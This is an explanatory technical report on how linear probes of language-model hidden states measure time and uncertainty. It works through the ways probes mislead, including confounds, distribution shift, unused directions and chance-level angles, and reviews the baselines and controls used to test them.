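# How probes of time and uncertainty inside language models fail, and how to test them

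## What probes of time and uncertainty measure, and three ways they fail

A probe is a small statistical model that predicts a chosen quantity from the numbers a language model computes internally while it processes text. Training the probe does not change the language model. Researchers have trained probes to predict the year a historical figure died, whether a model favors a near or a distant payoff, and whether the answer it has just produced is wrong. Some use probes to find out what a model has learned from its training data. Others want to use them to monitor deployed models and flag answers that look unreliable.

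Both uses assume that a good score on test data shows what the probe measures, but often it does not. The probe may detect something that only correlates with the quantity of interest. It may become inaccurate on a new kind of text. Or it may predict the quantity correctly from an internal feature that has no influence on what the model writes.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The pieces don't always match units of meaning. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) note that the open OLMo 2 models split "2002" into "200" and "2". The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the token's own vector and those of earlier tokens, then adds the update to the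 token's vector. A token's vector after a given layer is called a hidden state, or activation. After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token.

Llama-2-7B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, so a ten-token sentence produces 320 hidden states and about 1.3 million numbers. Anyone who fits a probe has to choose which hidden states to use. For a name, the usual choice is its last token, the first point at which the model has processed the whole name. For a long answer, many researchers average over all its tokens, a form of pooling. The choice can matter a good deal. When Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) decoded publication dates from news headlines in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, their probes did noticeably better on a full stop added after the headline than on its last word.

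### Fitting a linear probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced probes as a general tool. They studied image classifiers, and compared their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. At each layer they fitted a function of the form

f(h) = softmax(Wh + b)

where h is the hidden state, W is a matrix of weights, b is a vector of offsets, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log p, with p the probability that the probe gives to the right class. Alain and Bengio blocked this training signal from reaching the network, so that the measurement could not alter the thing measured.

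With only two classes, say "answer right" and "answer wrong", the same recipe becomes logistic regression:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

The vector w defines a direction in the space of hidden states, and w·h is larger the further a hidden state h lies along that direction. This is why researchers speak of "the truth direction" or "the time direction".

For a quantity such as a year, the standard tool is ridge regression. Stack n hidden states as the rows of a matrix A and the n known years in Y. The weights are then

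Ŵ = argmin ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖² = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

and the predictions are AŴ. The first term penalises errors. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets the balance. Without it, a probe with 4,096 weights and a few thousand examples can fit accidents of the sample. Some probes are not linear. Gurnee and Tegmark tried small neural networks in place of ridge regression and gained little or nothing, from which they concluded that the information was linearly available.

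A probe should be tested on data that was not used to build it. Researchers usually fit the probe's weights on one part of the data, choose settings such as the layer on a second part, and report the score on a third part used for neither. *LUMOS* (2026), a study that traces factual knowledge from training data to model outputs, chooses its layer on a separate development set. A random split is not always enough, because one artist may have dozens of songs from the same few years, and these could land on both sides of the split. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore keep all of each creator's works on the same side.

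In Alain and Bengio's experiments on ResNet-50, an image network, probe error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the deepest layer they tested. No layer can add information about the image, since each one only transforms what it receives. The probe score therefore measures how easily a linear function can extract the answer, not whether the answer is present. Probe error also fell in a small digit-recognition network with random, untrained weights, from 8% at the input to 2% in later layers. So some of a probe's success can come from the input and its transformation by random weights, without any learning by the network.

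### Scoring a probe

Accuracy is the share of cases a probe classifies correctly, and it means little without the share that a constant guess would get. For quantities the common score is R-squared:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is the true value, ŷ the prediction and ȳ the mean. A perfect probe scores 1, one that always predicts the mean scores 0, and a worse one goes negative.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a probe that gives every correct answer 0.02 and every wrong one 0.01 has a perfect AUROC, although its scores are useless as probabilities. AUROC doesn't measure calibration, which is whether, for example, answers given a 70% chance of being correct are correct 70% of the time.

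Uncertainty probes often face answers that are partly right, and for these the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) is more suitable. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, compute it by discarding answers one after another, the most uncertain first, and tracking the average quality of those that remain. The area A under that curve gives

PRR = (A(probe) − A(random)) / (A(oracle) − A(random))

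where the oracle discards the worst answers first. Random discarding scores 0 and the oracle 1. A probe that throws out the good answers goes below zero.

Every score for an uncertainty probe depends on labels for whether the model's answers are correct. These labels can come from an exact match with a reference answer, word overlap with it, a smaller model trained to judge factual consistency, or a large language model acting as judge. These methods do not always agree, especially on long answers, so the same probe can score better or worse depending on the labeling method.

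### Signals about time

"Time" covers several different targets:

- The date of an entity or event. The label is a year or a timestamp, and the probe predicts it from the hidden state at the name.
- The current year, meaning the year a model treats as the present.
- Past against future: whether the model treats a given year as lying behind or ahead of the present.
- The time horizon of a choice: whether the model is weighing near or distant consequences.
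- When the model learned something. The label is the stage of training at which a fact appeared, so the researcher has to know or control the order of the training data.
- Planned output. Here a hidden state early in an answer has to predict something that the model writes only later.

The best-known results concern dates. Gurnee and Tegmark ran the names of about 37,500 historical figures, 31,300 songs, films and books, and 28,400 *New York Times* headlines through the Llama-2 models and fitted ridge regressions to predict the dates from the models' activations. On the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, R² was about 0.84 for the death years of historical figures, 0.89 for the release dates of the works and 0.75 for the headlines. They decoded the latitude and longitude of places in the same way. They wrote that these results did not show that the model used the information.

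A model's "current year" can mean at least two different quantities. Van Adrichem and colleagues measured it mainly from outputs, using two tasks. One gave the model openings such as "In 1960 there" and recorded the first year at which present and future verb forms became more likely than past ones. The other asked for the year directly. After a model's first round of instruction training, both tasks gave a year within one year of its data cutoff. Despite this agreement, prompting the model with a different year shifted the stated year in 94.6% of attempts and the year implied by verb tense in only 1.7%, so a probe for one would be a poor guide to the other.

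The closest thing they found to a signal separating past from future is a single direction in OLMo2-7B. They identified it with distributed alignment search, which learns a subspace based on how changing it affects the output. When they swapped the component along this direction between two prompts with different years, the model's verb tense tended to change with it.

*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) describes probes for time horizons in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open model. The best probe separated short-term from long-term cases with 99.2% accuracy.

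### Signals about uncertainty

Uncertainty probes have a similar problem, because "the model is unsure" can mean that it cannot answer a question, that a particular answer is wrong, or that its answers vary between attempts.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, treated a model's ability to answer a question as a probability, P(IK), for "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and used the fraction that were correct as the target. They then added an extra output to the model and trained it to predict that fraction from the question alone. On held-out trivia questions, the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, reached an AUROC of 0.864. The extra output was not strictly a probe, because they retrained the whole model along with it. *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (2024) uses something closer to the modern meaning, a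 small network that predicts from the model's hidden states for the question whether its answer will be truthful.

Whether a statement is correct is a question about the world as much as about the model. For *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) compiled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, for example that the atomic number of hydrogen is 1, or that it is 34. They recorded a model's hidden states for each statement and trained a small non-linear classifier to tell true from false. They always tested the classifier on a topic absent from its training data, so that it could not rely on facts it had learned about, say, chemical elements. Average accuracy ranged from 71% to 83% depending on the language model, and the 71% is for the best of five layers. With sentence vectors from BERT, an older and smaller language model, the classifier's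 accuracy was 54%. The title overstates the result, since a false statement is not a lie and most of the statements came from tables. LUMOS still uses the method in 2026.

The third target is disagreement among sampled answers. The standard measure is semantic entropy, which Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025) summarise and use as a baseline in *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?* One samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and computes −Σ p log p over the groups' probabilities. Ten answers that all mean "Paris" give zero, while an even split between "Paris" and "Lyon" gives log 2, about 0.69. A trained probe can predict this number from a single hidden state, without repeated sampling. But the number measures inconsistency, so a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times also scores zero. On TriviaQA trivia questions, Dakhmouche and colleagues found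 that a probe for correctness outperformed semantic entropy on all four models they tried (AUROC 0.877 against 0.829 on Llama-3.1-8B), though their probe, unlike semantic entropy, requires correctness labels.

### Reading a confound

Among primary-school children, shoe size predicts reading ability fairly well because both increase with age, but measuring feet would teach a researcher nothing about reading. Statisticians call age a confounder in this case. This report uses "confound" more broadly, for any property that varies with the target in the data, so that a probe can detect it instead of the target.

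Gurnee and Tegmark describe how a linear probe can predict locations well even if the model has no map. If the model stores only which country each place is in, the probe can assign each country feature the latitude of that country's centre and add them up. The geometry then comes from the labels used to train the probe. A probe could do the same for dates, using features for decades or centuries. To test for this, they left whole blocks of data out of training, such as a century of historical figures, and tested the probe on the missing block. They measured error as the share of other entities that the probe placed closer to an entity's correct date or location than it placed the entity itself, so guessing would give 0.5. For the largest model, the error more than doubled when a country was left out, from 0.071 to 0.164. When a century was left out, it rose only from 0.115 to 0.119. They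 called this weak evidence for a real scale, since a hierarchy of categories that cut across centuries would also pass.

Question difficulty is the obvious confound for probes of uncertainty. A hard question is hard for most models, so a probe can predict failure without reading anything specific to the model. Kadavath and colleagues tested for this by comparing two 12-billion-parameter models, trained on different data, on the questions that only one of them got right. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only it could answer and 0.408 on those only model B could. Model B's averages were 0.477 on its own questions and 0.409 on model A's. P(IK) therefore contains some information specific to the model, but the gap is only about six percentage points, so general difficulty could still explain much of the score.

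A probe that seems to detect planned output may only be picking up information already in the prompt. *What is temporal awareness?*, an undated page from a research project on time horizons in models, reports a code-writing test in which the function's name and inputs alone predicted the later output as well as a probe of the model's internals did. The probe's accuracy in that test is therefore not evidence that the model planned.

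### Losing the target after a shift

A wristwatch set in London shows the right time there but is hours off in Tokyo. Although the watch still works, the relation between the position of its hands and the local time has changed.

Azaria and Mitchell trained their classifier only on affirmative statements, and Levinstein and Herrmann later showed that it failed on negated ones, as *Truth is Universal* (2024) recounts. Testing on new topics had not exposed this weakness because the new statements were also affirmative. When P(IK) was trained on trivia alone, its AUROC was 0.606 on LAMBADA, a task in which the model supplies the last word of a passage. It rose to 0.853 when Kadavath and colleagues added LAMBADA and two other tasks to the training data. Stacey and colleagues find that current uncertainty probes also lose much of their value on unfamiliar tasks, even though a new probe trained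 on the new data still works.

A confound can cause such a loss, as when shoe size stops predicting reading ability once adults join the sample. The loss can also occur without a confound. For example, a model may represent correctness along different directions in short factual answers and in summaries. A probe fitted to the short answers would then measure correctness in those answers but still fail on the summaries.

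### Reading a direction the model does not use

A thermometer on a living-room wall can be accurate without controlling the heating. If the boiler takes its signal from a separate sensor in the hall, warming the thermometer with a hand raises its reading but doesn't change the heating.

A probe can find information in a hidden state that later layers never use. Its score on held-out data cannot show whether they use it. Testing this requires changing the hidden state during a run and observing the output, either by steering, which adds a direction, or by ablation, which removes one.

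Gurnee and Tegmark took a step towards such a test. They searched Llama-2-7B for individual neurons aligned with the probe's time direction, fixed one of them at a range of values, and had the model complete sentences about when a famous song, film and book were written. The predicted decade changed in all three cases. They regarded such neurons as very strong evidence that the model uses its representation of time. That conclusion seems too strong for a test on three sentences. The experiment shows that one neuron correlated with dates can affect the output, but not that the model relies on the direction the probe found.

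In Rios-Sialer and colleagues' model, probes read the time horizon best at layer 26, but steering was weak there. Steering worked best at layers 19 to 22, where it raised the relative odds of a long-term completion by a factor of up to 3.4. This mismatch is only suggestive, because a change made at a late layer has fewer layers left to work through. Their behavioural test is stronger evidence that the model's decisions did not follow the time information it had available. They offered the model $20,000 in six months or a larger sum in ten years, with a deadline that only the six-month option could meet. It chose the ten-year option about half the time, and its choices depended on the order in which the options appeared. Yet on other prompts, the same model's hidden states arranged time horizons neatly from seconds to centuries.

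### What goes wrong in use

How much each failure matters depends on what the probe is for. Researchers who claim that a model contains a timeline have to rule out confounds, and they also need an intervention if they claim that the model reasons with it. A probe used to monitor for errors can be useful even if the model doesn't use the direction it reads. It can also be useful if it tracks a confound such as question difficulty, because models make more errors on hard questions. But a monitor that tracks only difficulty will miss errors on easy questions, which are the mistakes users are least likely to catch.

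Shifts are the more serious danger for monitors, because correctness labels are rarely available in deployment and the probe keeps producing scores whether or not they are still accurate. Even a change in how common false statements are can make a monitor unreliable. Azaria and Mitchell tested their classifier on equal numbers of true and false statements, and suggested that a system might mark or delete the ones it rejects. If a classifier is right 80% of the time on both true and false statements, and ten in every hundred statements are false, it will catch eight of the false ones but also reject eighteen true ones.

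The project behind *What is temporal awareness?* aims for a more ambitious monitor, which would compare the time horizon a model states with the horizon its hidden states imply and treat a gap as a warning. A confound in the wording of the prompts or a conversation unlike the training data could make the monitor report a gap that does not exist. If the probe reads a direction the model does not use, the gap may be real but have no bearing on what the model does next.

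## Theory: why a probe can be accurate and still measure the wrong thing

Some of the reasons a probe can mislead follow from fairly simple mathematics and would remain even with unlimited, correctly labelled data.

### The text already contains the answer

A language model computes its hidden states from the text it receives and its own fixed weights, and from nothing else. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, drew an awkward conclusion from this. They treated a probe as a way of estimating mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For a property T and a representation R,

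I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at R, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If a year is equally likely to be past or future, H(T) is one bit. A representation that settles the matter has one bit of mutual information with the property.

A probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information between T and R. Its average cross-entropy can't fall below H(T | R), because no probe beats the ideal predictor, so subtracting the cross-entropy from H(T) can't overestimate the mutual information. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so Pimentel and colleagues advised researchers to use the best probe they can build, however complex. The usual advice was to keep probes simple so that a good score would reflect the representation and not the probe's own learning, but their framework doesn't distinguish between the two.

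They then showed that the number itself is uninformative about the model. Processing cannot add information, a rule known as the data-processing inequality, so the hidden states R hold at most as much information about T as the sentence S does. Now assume that no two sentences produce the same hidden states. One could then in principle work backwards from R to S, and the inequality applies in that direction too:

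I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R) ≥ I(T; S)

The two amounts are equal, whatever the property and however well or badly the model was trained.

This holds even for facts such as death years, although the name "Ada Lovelace" does not spell out 1852. Mutual information concerns what the best conceivable reader could learn, and a reader who knew every biography could give the year from the name. The same reader could give it from any vector unique to that name, including one from an untrained network. Likewise, the text determines the hidden states, so it holds as much information as they do about whether an answer is wrong, although a reader might have to rerun the whole model to extract it.

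The assumption that each sentence has a unique hidden state is mild. There are only countably many sentences and uncountably many possible vectors, so two sentences should almost never share exactly the same vector, ignoring numerical rounding. For a model that processes text from left to right, "the sentence" has to mean the text up to the token in question. The more important assumption is that the reader is perfect, with no limit on computation or training data.

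Pimentel and colleagues' experiments show how far real probes are from that ideal. They predicted parts of speech in eleven languages from BERT's hidden states, and compared the results with those from fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. In theory BERT cannot do worse, because its hidden state also identifies the word. But it did worse in six of the eleven languages, and the largest gap, in Turkish, was 4.2% of the total uncertainty about parts of speech. They attributed this to the difficulty of fitting probes with limited data. On grammatical relations between words, which depend more on context, BERT's lead was at most 12%. They concluded that the field needed a definition of how easily information can be extracted, and left that work to others.

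### What it costs to extract the answer

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured the cost in bits. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the hidden states, but only the sender has the labels. With 1,000 labels that are each "past" or "future", sending them outright takes 1,000 bits. If the sender has a probe that gives the right label a probability of 0.9 every time, each label costs only −log₂ 0.9, or 0.152 bits, and the total falls to 152. But the receiver needs the probe as well. If describing it takes 900 bits, the total is 1,052 and the probe has saved nothing. The description length is

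L = L(probe) − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ)

where hᵢ is a hidden state and yᵢ its label.

The sender can also avoid sending the probe. It transmits a small first block of labels directly (0.1% of the data in Voita and Titov's work), and both sides train the same probe on it. The sender uses that probe to encode the next block, both sides retrain on everything sent so far, and the process repeats. The fewer examples a probe needs to pick up a signal, the shorter the code.

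They tested this on ELMo, an early language model, with real parts of speech and with a control task in which each word had an arbitrary tag. On ELMo's word vectors before context is added, a small neural network reached 93.7% accuracy on the real tags and 96.3% on the arbitrary ones. Accuracy alone would suggest that the vectors encode the arbitrary tags better than parts of speech. The description length was shorter for the real tags, at 163 kilobits compared with 267, because the probe needed many more effective weights to memorise the arbitrary tags than to learn the pattern in the real ones. Across ten probe designs on these vectors, accuracy put the two tasks in the wrong order eight times, while description length put them in the right order every time.

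Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, changed the definition of information instead. They fix a family V of predictors that the reader may use, and define usable information as

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average value of −log p that any predictor in V can achieve given X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without X. If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary mutual information. Their example is an intercepted message in cipher, which has high mutual information with the enemy's plans but almost no usable information for a reader who can't break the code. Decrypting the message creates usable information, so the data-processing inequality doesn't hold for usable information. A later layer can therefore have more information usable by a linear probe than an earlier one, as Alain and Bengio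 found in image networks.

If V contains only linear predictors with normally distributed errors of fixed size, usable information equals R² multiplied by the variance of the target. The R² of 0.84 that Gurnee and Tegmark reported for death years therefore already measures how easily a linear predictor can extract them. This is a good answer to Pimentel and colleagues. A perfect predictor could also recover death years from random vectors, but a linear probe trained on random vectors for some names could not predict the death years for other names.

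A weakness of this answer is that someone has to choose the reader. The reader that matters for the model's behaviour is the stack of later layers, which is not a linear probe. Those layers may extract information that a linear probe misses. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a highly nonlinear encoding can have high mutual information and low usable information. The later layers may also make no use of information that a linear probe easily finds.

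Comparisons between different targets are also unreliable. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) point out that a probe's loss depends on the scale and complexity of its target, and need not follow mutual information even in simple cases. This matters for a claim that a model plans ten tokens ahead but not fifty, because the two targets may differ in difficulty. Rather than train a probe on labels, they compress groups of hidden states into discrete codes and estimate the mutual information between the codes. But the compressor is also a trained network that discards information, and they rely only on comparisons within one experiment.

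None of these measures distinguishes a target from a confound, because a confound that is easy to extract also yields a short code and a large amount of usable information.

### A confound in numbers

Let z be how likely a model's answer is to be wrong, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Let c be how rare the names in the question are, on the same scale. In the training data, trivia questions about obscure people tend to get wrong answers, and the correlation between c and z is 0.9. The hidden state has two features:

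x₁ = z + noise of variance 4

x₂ = c + noise of variance 0.25

All the noise is independent. The first feature holds the real signal, but noisily, and the second is a clean record of the proxy.

The variances of the features are 5 and 1.25, and their covariance is 0.9. Their covariances with z are 1 and 0.9. Least squares picks the weights that solve

5w₁ + 0.9w₂ = 1

0.9w₁ + 1.25w₂ = 0.9

which gives w₁ = 0.44/5.44 ≈ 0.08 and w₂ = 3.60/5.44 ≈ 0.66. The probe's R² is w₁ × 1 + w₂ × 0.9, or about 0.68. The proxy alone would have reached 0.65 and the real signal alone 0.20, so almost all of the score comes from the rarity of names. Least squares has made no mistake here. On this data the proxy is the better predictor, more training examples would only pin down the same weights more precisely, and a held-out set from the same source would confirm the 0.68.

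Now apply the probe to arithmetic word problems whose characters have names picked at random. Rarity varies as much as before but has nothing to do with errors, so the correlation between c and z is 0. The probe's predictions have covariance 0.081 with z and variance 0.580, and therefore

R² = 2 × 0.081 − 0.580 ≈ −0.42

Always guessing the average would do better than the old probe. The correlation between the old probe's prediction and the target is 0.081/√0.580, about 0.11. A new probe fitted to the word problems puts a weight of 0.20 on the first feature and zero on the second, and its R² is 0.20. The signal in the hidden state is exactly as strong as before, but the old probe fails to recover it.

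Recalibration would not help much. Rescaling the old probe's output would remove the negative R², but could raise R² only to the square of the correlation, about 0.01. If all the variables are normally distributed and the worse half of the cases counts as wrong, the old probe's AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.55, while the new probe's is 0.70.

The example also shows that usable information does not measure how well a previously trained probe performs. Usable information can never be negative, because the best predictor in the family can ignore the hidden state. For a linear reader, it is 0.68 on the trivia questions and 0.20 on the word problems, with a probe fitted to each dataset. The −0.42 comes from a probe that was trained earlier and not refitted.

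A fall in the correlation between proxy and target from 0.9 to 0 is an extreme assumption. For a correlation of ρ, the old probe's R² is about −0.42 + 1.22ρ, so it falls by 0.12 for every 0.1 drop in ρ and reaches zero at ρ ≈ 0.34. The calculation also assumes that the noise stays the same, but a real change of task might alter it.

### Weights for reading, directions for writing

A probe's weights can misrepresent where a model keeps a signal, even when there is no confound and the probe is perfect. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) showed this in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, a paper about brain recordings. A surgeon who used a classifier's weights as a map of the brain might cut the wrong tissue.

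In the simplest case, one sensor picks up a signal of interest plus the heartbeat, x₁ = s + d, and a second sensor picks up only the heartbeat, x₂ = d. Subtracting the second from the first gives s exactly, so the ideal weights are (1, −1). The second sensor gets a weight of the same size as the first, although it picks up none of the signal, because it cancels the heartbeat. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor, and *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives a medical example. A disease may depend on blood pressure and not on age, but normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good predictor has to use age to correct the reading. In a hidden state, topic or sentence length could act as a suppressor for a date or uncertainty signal.

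The reading weights w extract the signal, ŝ = w·h. They can differ from the writing direction a, which Haufe and colleagues call an activation pattern. This is the direction in which the hidden state moves when the signal changes, h = a·s + noise. In the heartbeat example, w is (1, −1) and a is (1, 0). Adding a to the data raises the signal by one and changes nothing else, while adding w raises the signal by two and lowers the heartbeat by one. Steering a model along a probe's weights may therefore change other things besides the signal.

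For a single signal, the conversion is

a ∝ Σw

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. Each entry of Σw is the covariance between one number in the hidden state and the probe's output. The two directions are sure to agree only when the numbers in the hidden state are uncorrelated and equally variable.

Haufe and colleagues also work through a case with two classes. The class averages are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so only the first number distinguishes them. Within each class the variances are 1.02 and 0.15 and the covariance is −0.30. The best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2), with twice as much weight on the number that doesn't differ between the classes. The reason is that when the first number is too high by chance, the second tends to be too low, so adding twice the second cuts the noise variance from 1.02 to 0.42. The correlation with the class label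 rises from 0.83 for the first number alone to 0.92. Multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of all the data, in which the first variance is 3.27, gives

(3.27 × 1 − 0.30 × 2, −0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2) = (2.67, 0)

which correctly points along the first number only. It is also the direction of the difference between the class averages, as it always is for this type of classifier.

The correction assumes that signals add linearly and that what the probe leaves unexplained is uncorrelated with its output. It also treats the probe's output as the signal of interest. For the trivia probe above, it gives (1, 0.9), which would mean that both features carry the error signal almost equally, but the second holds only the rarity of names. Covariance can reveal a suppressor, which is unrelated to the target, but not a confound, which varies with the target in that data.

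*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026) describes earlier work in which steering a language model along the difference between class averages sometimes worked better than steering along a trained probe's weights. The paper tests a continuous range of directions between the two and finds that the best direction depends on the concept, the layer, the steering method and the texts. The writing direction is therefore a sensible first choice, but it is not guaranteed to work best.

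### Why most directions are nearly perpendicular

Almost any two directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are close to 90° apart. So if a probe finds one direction and an experiment on the model's behaviour finds another, an angle near 90° between them does not prove that the probe has missed what the model uses.

Take a fixed vector of length 1 and call its direction the first axis. A random vector u of length 1 has coordinates whose squares add up to 1:

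u₁² + u₂² + … + u_d² = 1

Suppose u is a random unit vector in d dimensions, equally likely to point in any direction, and the first axis lies along a second, fixed vector. The squares of u's d components sum to 1, so each square averages 1/d. The squared cosine of the angle between the two vectors is u₁², so it also averages 1/d. A squared cosine of 1/d corresponds to an angle of about 55° in three dimensions and 88.8° in 2,304 dimensions, the width of Google's Gemma 2 2B model. *On Graphical Models and Convex Geometry* (2021) cites a result that in 100 dimensions, more than 12 million random lines can be drawn with every pair at least 60° apart.

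Probes often use more than one direction. A probe for a date that repeats every year needs two, one for the sine and one for the cosine of the date's position in the calendar. Comparing planes or larger subspaces requires a list of principal angles, which *Blade Products and the Angle Bivector of Subspaces* (2019) defines step by step. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later angle is the smallest between directions perpendicular to all those already chosen.

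Suppose both subspaces have k dimensions and one of them is random. Projecting a vector of length 1 onto the random subspace keeps k of the squared coordinates above, so the squared length that survives averages k/d. The other subspace has k perpendicular unit vectors, which together keep k²/d. This total equals the sum of the squared cosines of the k principal angles, so each squared cosine averages k/d, and the typical angle is

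θ ≈ arccos √(k/d)

For k = 2 and d = 2,304 this is arccos 0.0295, or 88.3°. *When and How Long?* (Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss, 2026) uses this figure as the chance level when comparing a date probe with a subspace found by intervention. Strictly, 88.3° is the angle whose cosine equals the root-mean-square cosine. The average of the angles themselves is nearer 88.6°, and it varies by about half a degree either way from one pair of random planes to another.

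The calculation assumes that random directions are spread evenly over all d dimensions. Hidden states may vary mainly within a much smaller space, which would change the chance level. If both methods could only find planes inside the same 100 dimensions, the formula would give 82°, and planes measured at 88° would be unusually far apart instead of typical. Averaging the angles can also hide an overlap. Two planes that share one direction and are otherwise perpendicular have principal angles of 0° and 90°, with a mean of 45°, and in larger subspaces a single shared direction moves the mean much less. Comparing each angle with simulated ones is safer. *Multi-faceted Neuroimaging Data Integration via Analysis of Subspaces* (2024) does this by drawing random directions and counting an angle as large only if it exceeds a low percentile of the random angles.

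Angles well below the chance level are strong evidence of overlap. In 2,304 dimensions, two single directions chosen at random would almost never be as close as 80°, even though 80° is nearly perpendicular.

An angle near 90° is much weaker evidence and doesn't prove that the probe reads a different signal from the one the model uses. In an extended version of the heartbeat example, one number in the hidden state is the signal plus 900 independent disturbances of ordinary size, and 900 other numbers each equal a different one of those disturbances. The ideal probe has a weight of 1 on the first number and −1 on each of the others. It recovers the signal exactly, yet its weights lie at arccos(1/√901), or 88.1°, from the direction in which the model writes that signal.

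Such an angle also can't prove that the model ignores the direction the probe reads. A model might keep the same date in two perpendicular directions and use both. If an intervention found only one of them, the other would look irrelevant because it lies at 90° to the first. Fadnavis and colleagues note that a subspace perpendicular to the one they intervene on can still affect the output by another route.

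## Baselines and controls: what else could explain a probe's accuracy

A probe's accuracy means little without a comparison. The usual comparisons are the same probe trained on meaningless labels, the same probe applied to an untrained network, and a predictor that never sees the hidden states. Each rules out a different explanation, so a probe can pass one and fail another.

### Control tasks and selectivity

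A probe with many weights can learn a task on its own, by memorising which label goes with which word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how easily a probe does this. It relies on the kind of control task that Voita and Titov later used, in which every word has a fixed but random tag. A probe that predicts such tags in new sentences must have memorised them from its own training data. They defined

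selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

and applied it to probes that read parts of speech from ELMo. On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe reached 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The network is no better at the real task in practice, and its score says less about ELMo because it could have memorised most of the answers. Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. On the second layer the linear probe's accuracy was slightly lower, at 96.6%, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4.

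This control is less useful for most probes of time and uncertainty. A probe can learn the random tags in Hewitt and Liang's setup because the same words recur in the training and test sentences. But Gurnee and Tegmark's probes for death years were trained on each name only once and tested on new names. If every name were assigned a random year, no probe could predict the years for new names better than chance, however many weights it had, so subtracting the control score would add no information.

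The control becomes useful again when many examples share a source, as when a thousand trivia questions come from twenty templates or dozens of songs come from one artist. Each template or artist should then get one random label, shared by all its examples. If a probe can predict these labels on the test set, it can recognise templates or artists from the training set, and the split between training and test data is too weak.

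Selectivity doesn't detect confounds. The trivia probe in the worked example above, which mostly read how rare the names in a question were, would be highly selective because it predicted the real labels for new questions and could not have predicted random ones.

### Untrained networks

A second comparison uses the same texts, labels and probe, but replaces the model with a copy that has random weights. Any accuracy the probe achieves on the copy comes from the text and the architecture. This accuracy can be considerable, as Alain and Bengio's untrained digit network showed.

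Probes can do very well on language models with random weights. On an untrained Pythia 1.4B, an open language model, a probe predicts dates with an R² of 0.956. An untrained model gives each token a random vector, and in thousands of dimensions these vectors are nearly perpendicular, so a linear probe can give each token its own weight. Attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, tends to spread over them fairly evenly when the weights are random. The last hidden state therefore contains a blurred record of the earlier words, and a probe on it works much like a classifier that counts words.

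An untrained copy of the model gives a probe less information about people's death years, but still some. Someone named "Gaius" probably lived in antiquity, and a probe can learn that from the token alone.

If a probe is more accurate on the trained model than on an untrained copy, training made the target easier to extract. But the probe may be relying on topic, style or difficulty, which training also makes easier to extract. A probe that detects only question difficulty could therefore score much higher on the trained model. Hidden states from random weights can also have a different scale, so for a fair comparison the probe's penalty λ on large weights must be chosen separately for each network.

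### Predictors that see only the text

The third comparison is with a predictor that doesn't use the language model being probed. Its inputs may be word counts, the length of the question, the name of the dataset, or sentence vectors from a smaller model. Azaria and Mitchell's baseline used sentence vectors from BERT.

A text-only predictor can't be a neutral standard. As Pimentel and colleagues' argument implies, a perfect one would match any probe, and a poor one will do worse than almost any. A researcher therefore has to choose a predictor that represents a specific rival explanation. If a date probe might be relying on period vocabulary, the predictor should use word counts. If an uncertainty probe might be relying on question difficulty, the predictor should use the question's topic and length, or how often other models get it wrong.

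When the text-only predictor does as well as the probe, the probe's score is no longer evidence for anything beyond the text. But the two may still rely on different cues. Suppose each is right on 80 of 100 cases. They could be right on the same 80, or both could be right on 65, the probe alone on 15, the text predictor alone on another 15, and neither on 5. In the second case, the hidden states supply something that the text features lack. Comparing a predictor fitted to the text features with one fitted to the text features plus the hidden states would help distinguish the two cases.

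### Probes for planned output

Language is repetitive, so a probe for planned output can often be right even when there is no plan. If the five most common tokens made up a fifth of a text, a predictor that always guessed those five would include the correct token 20% of the time.

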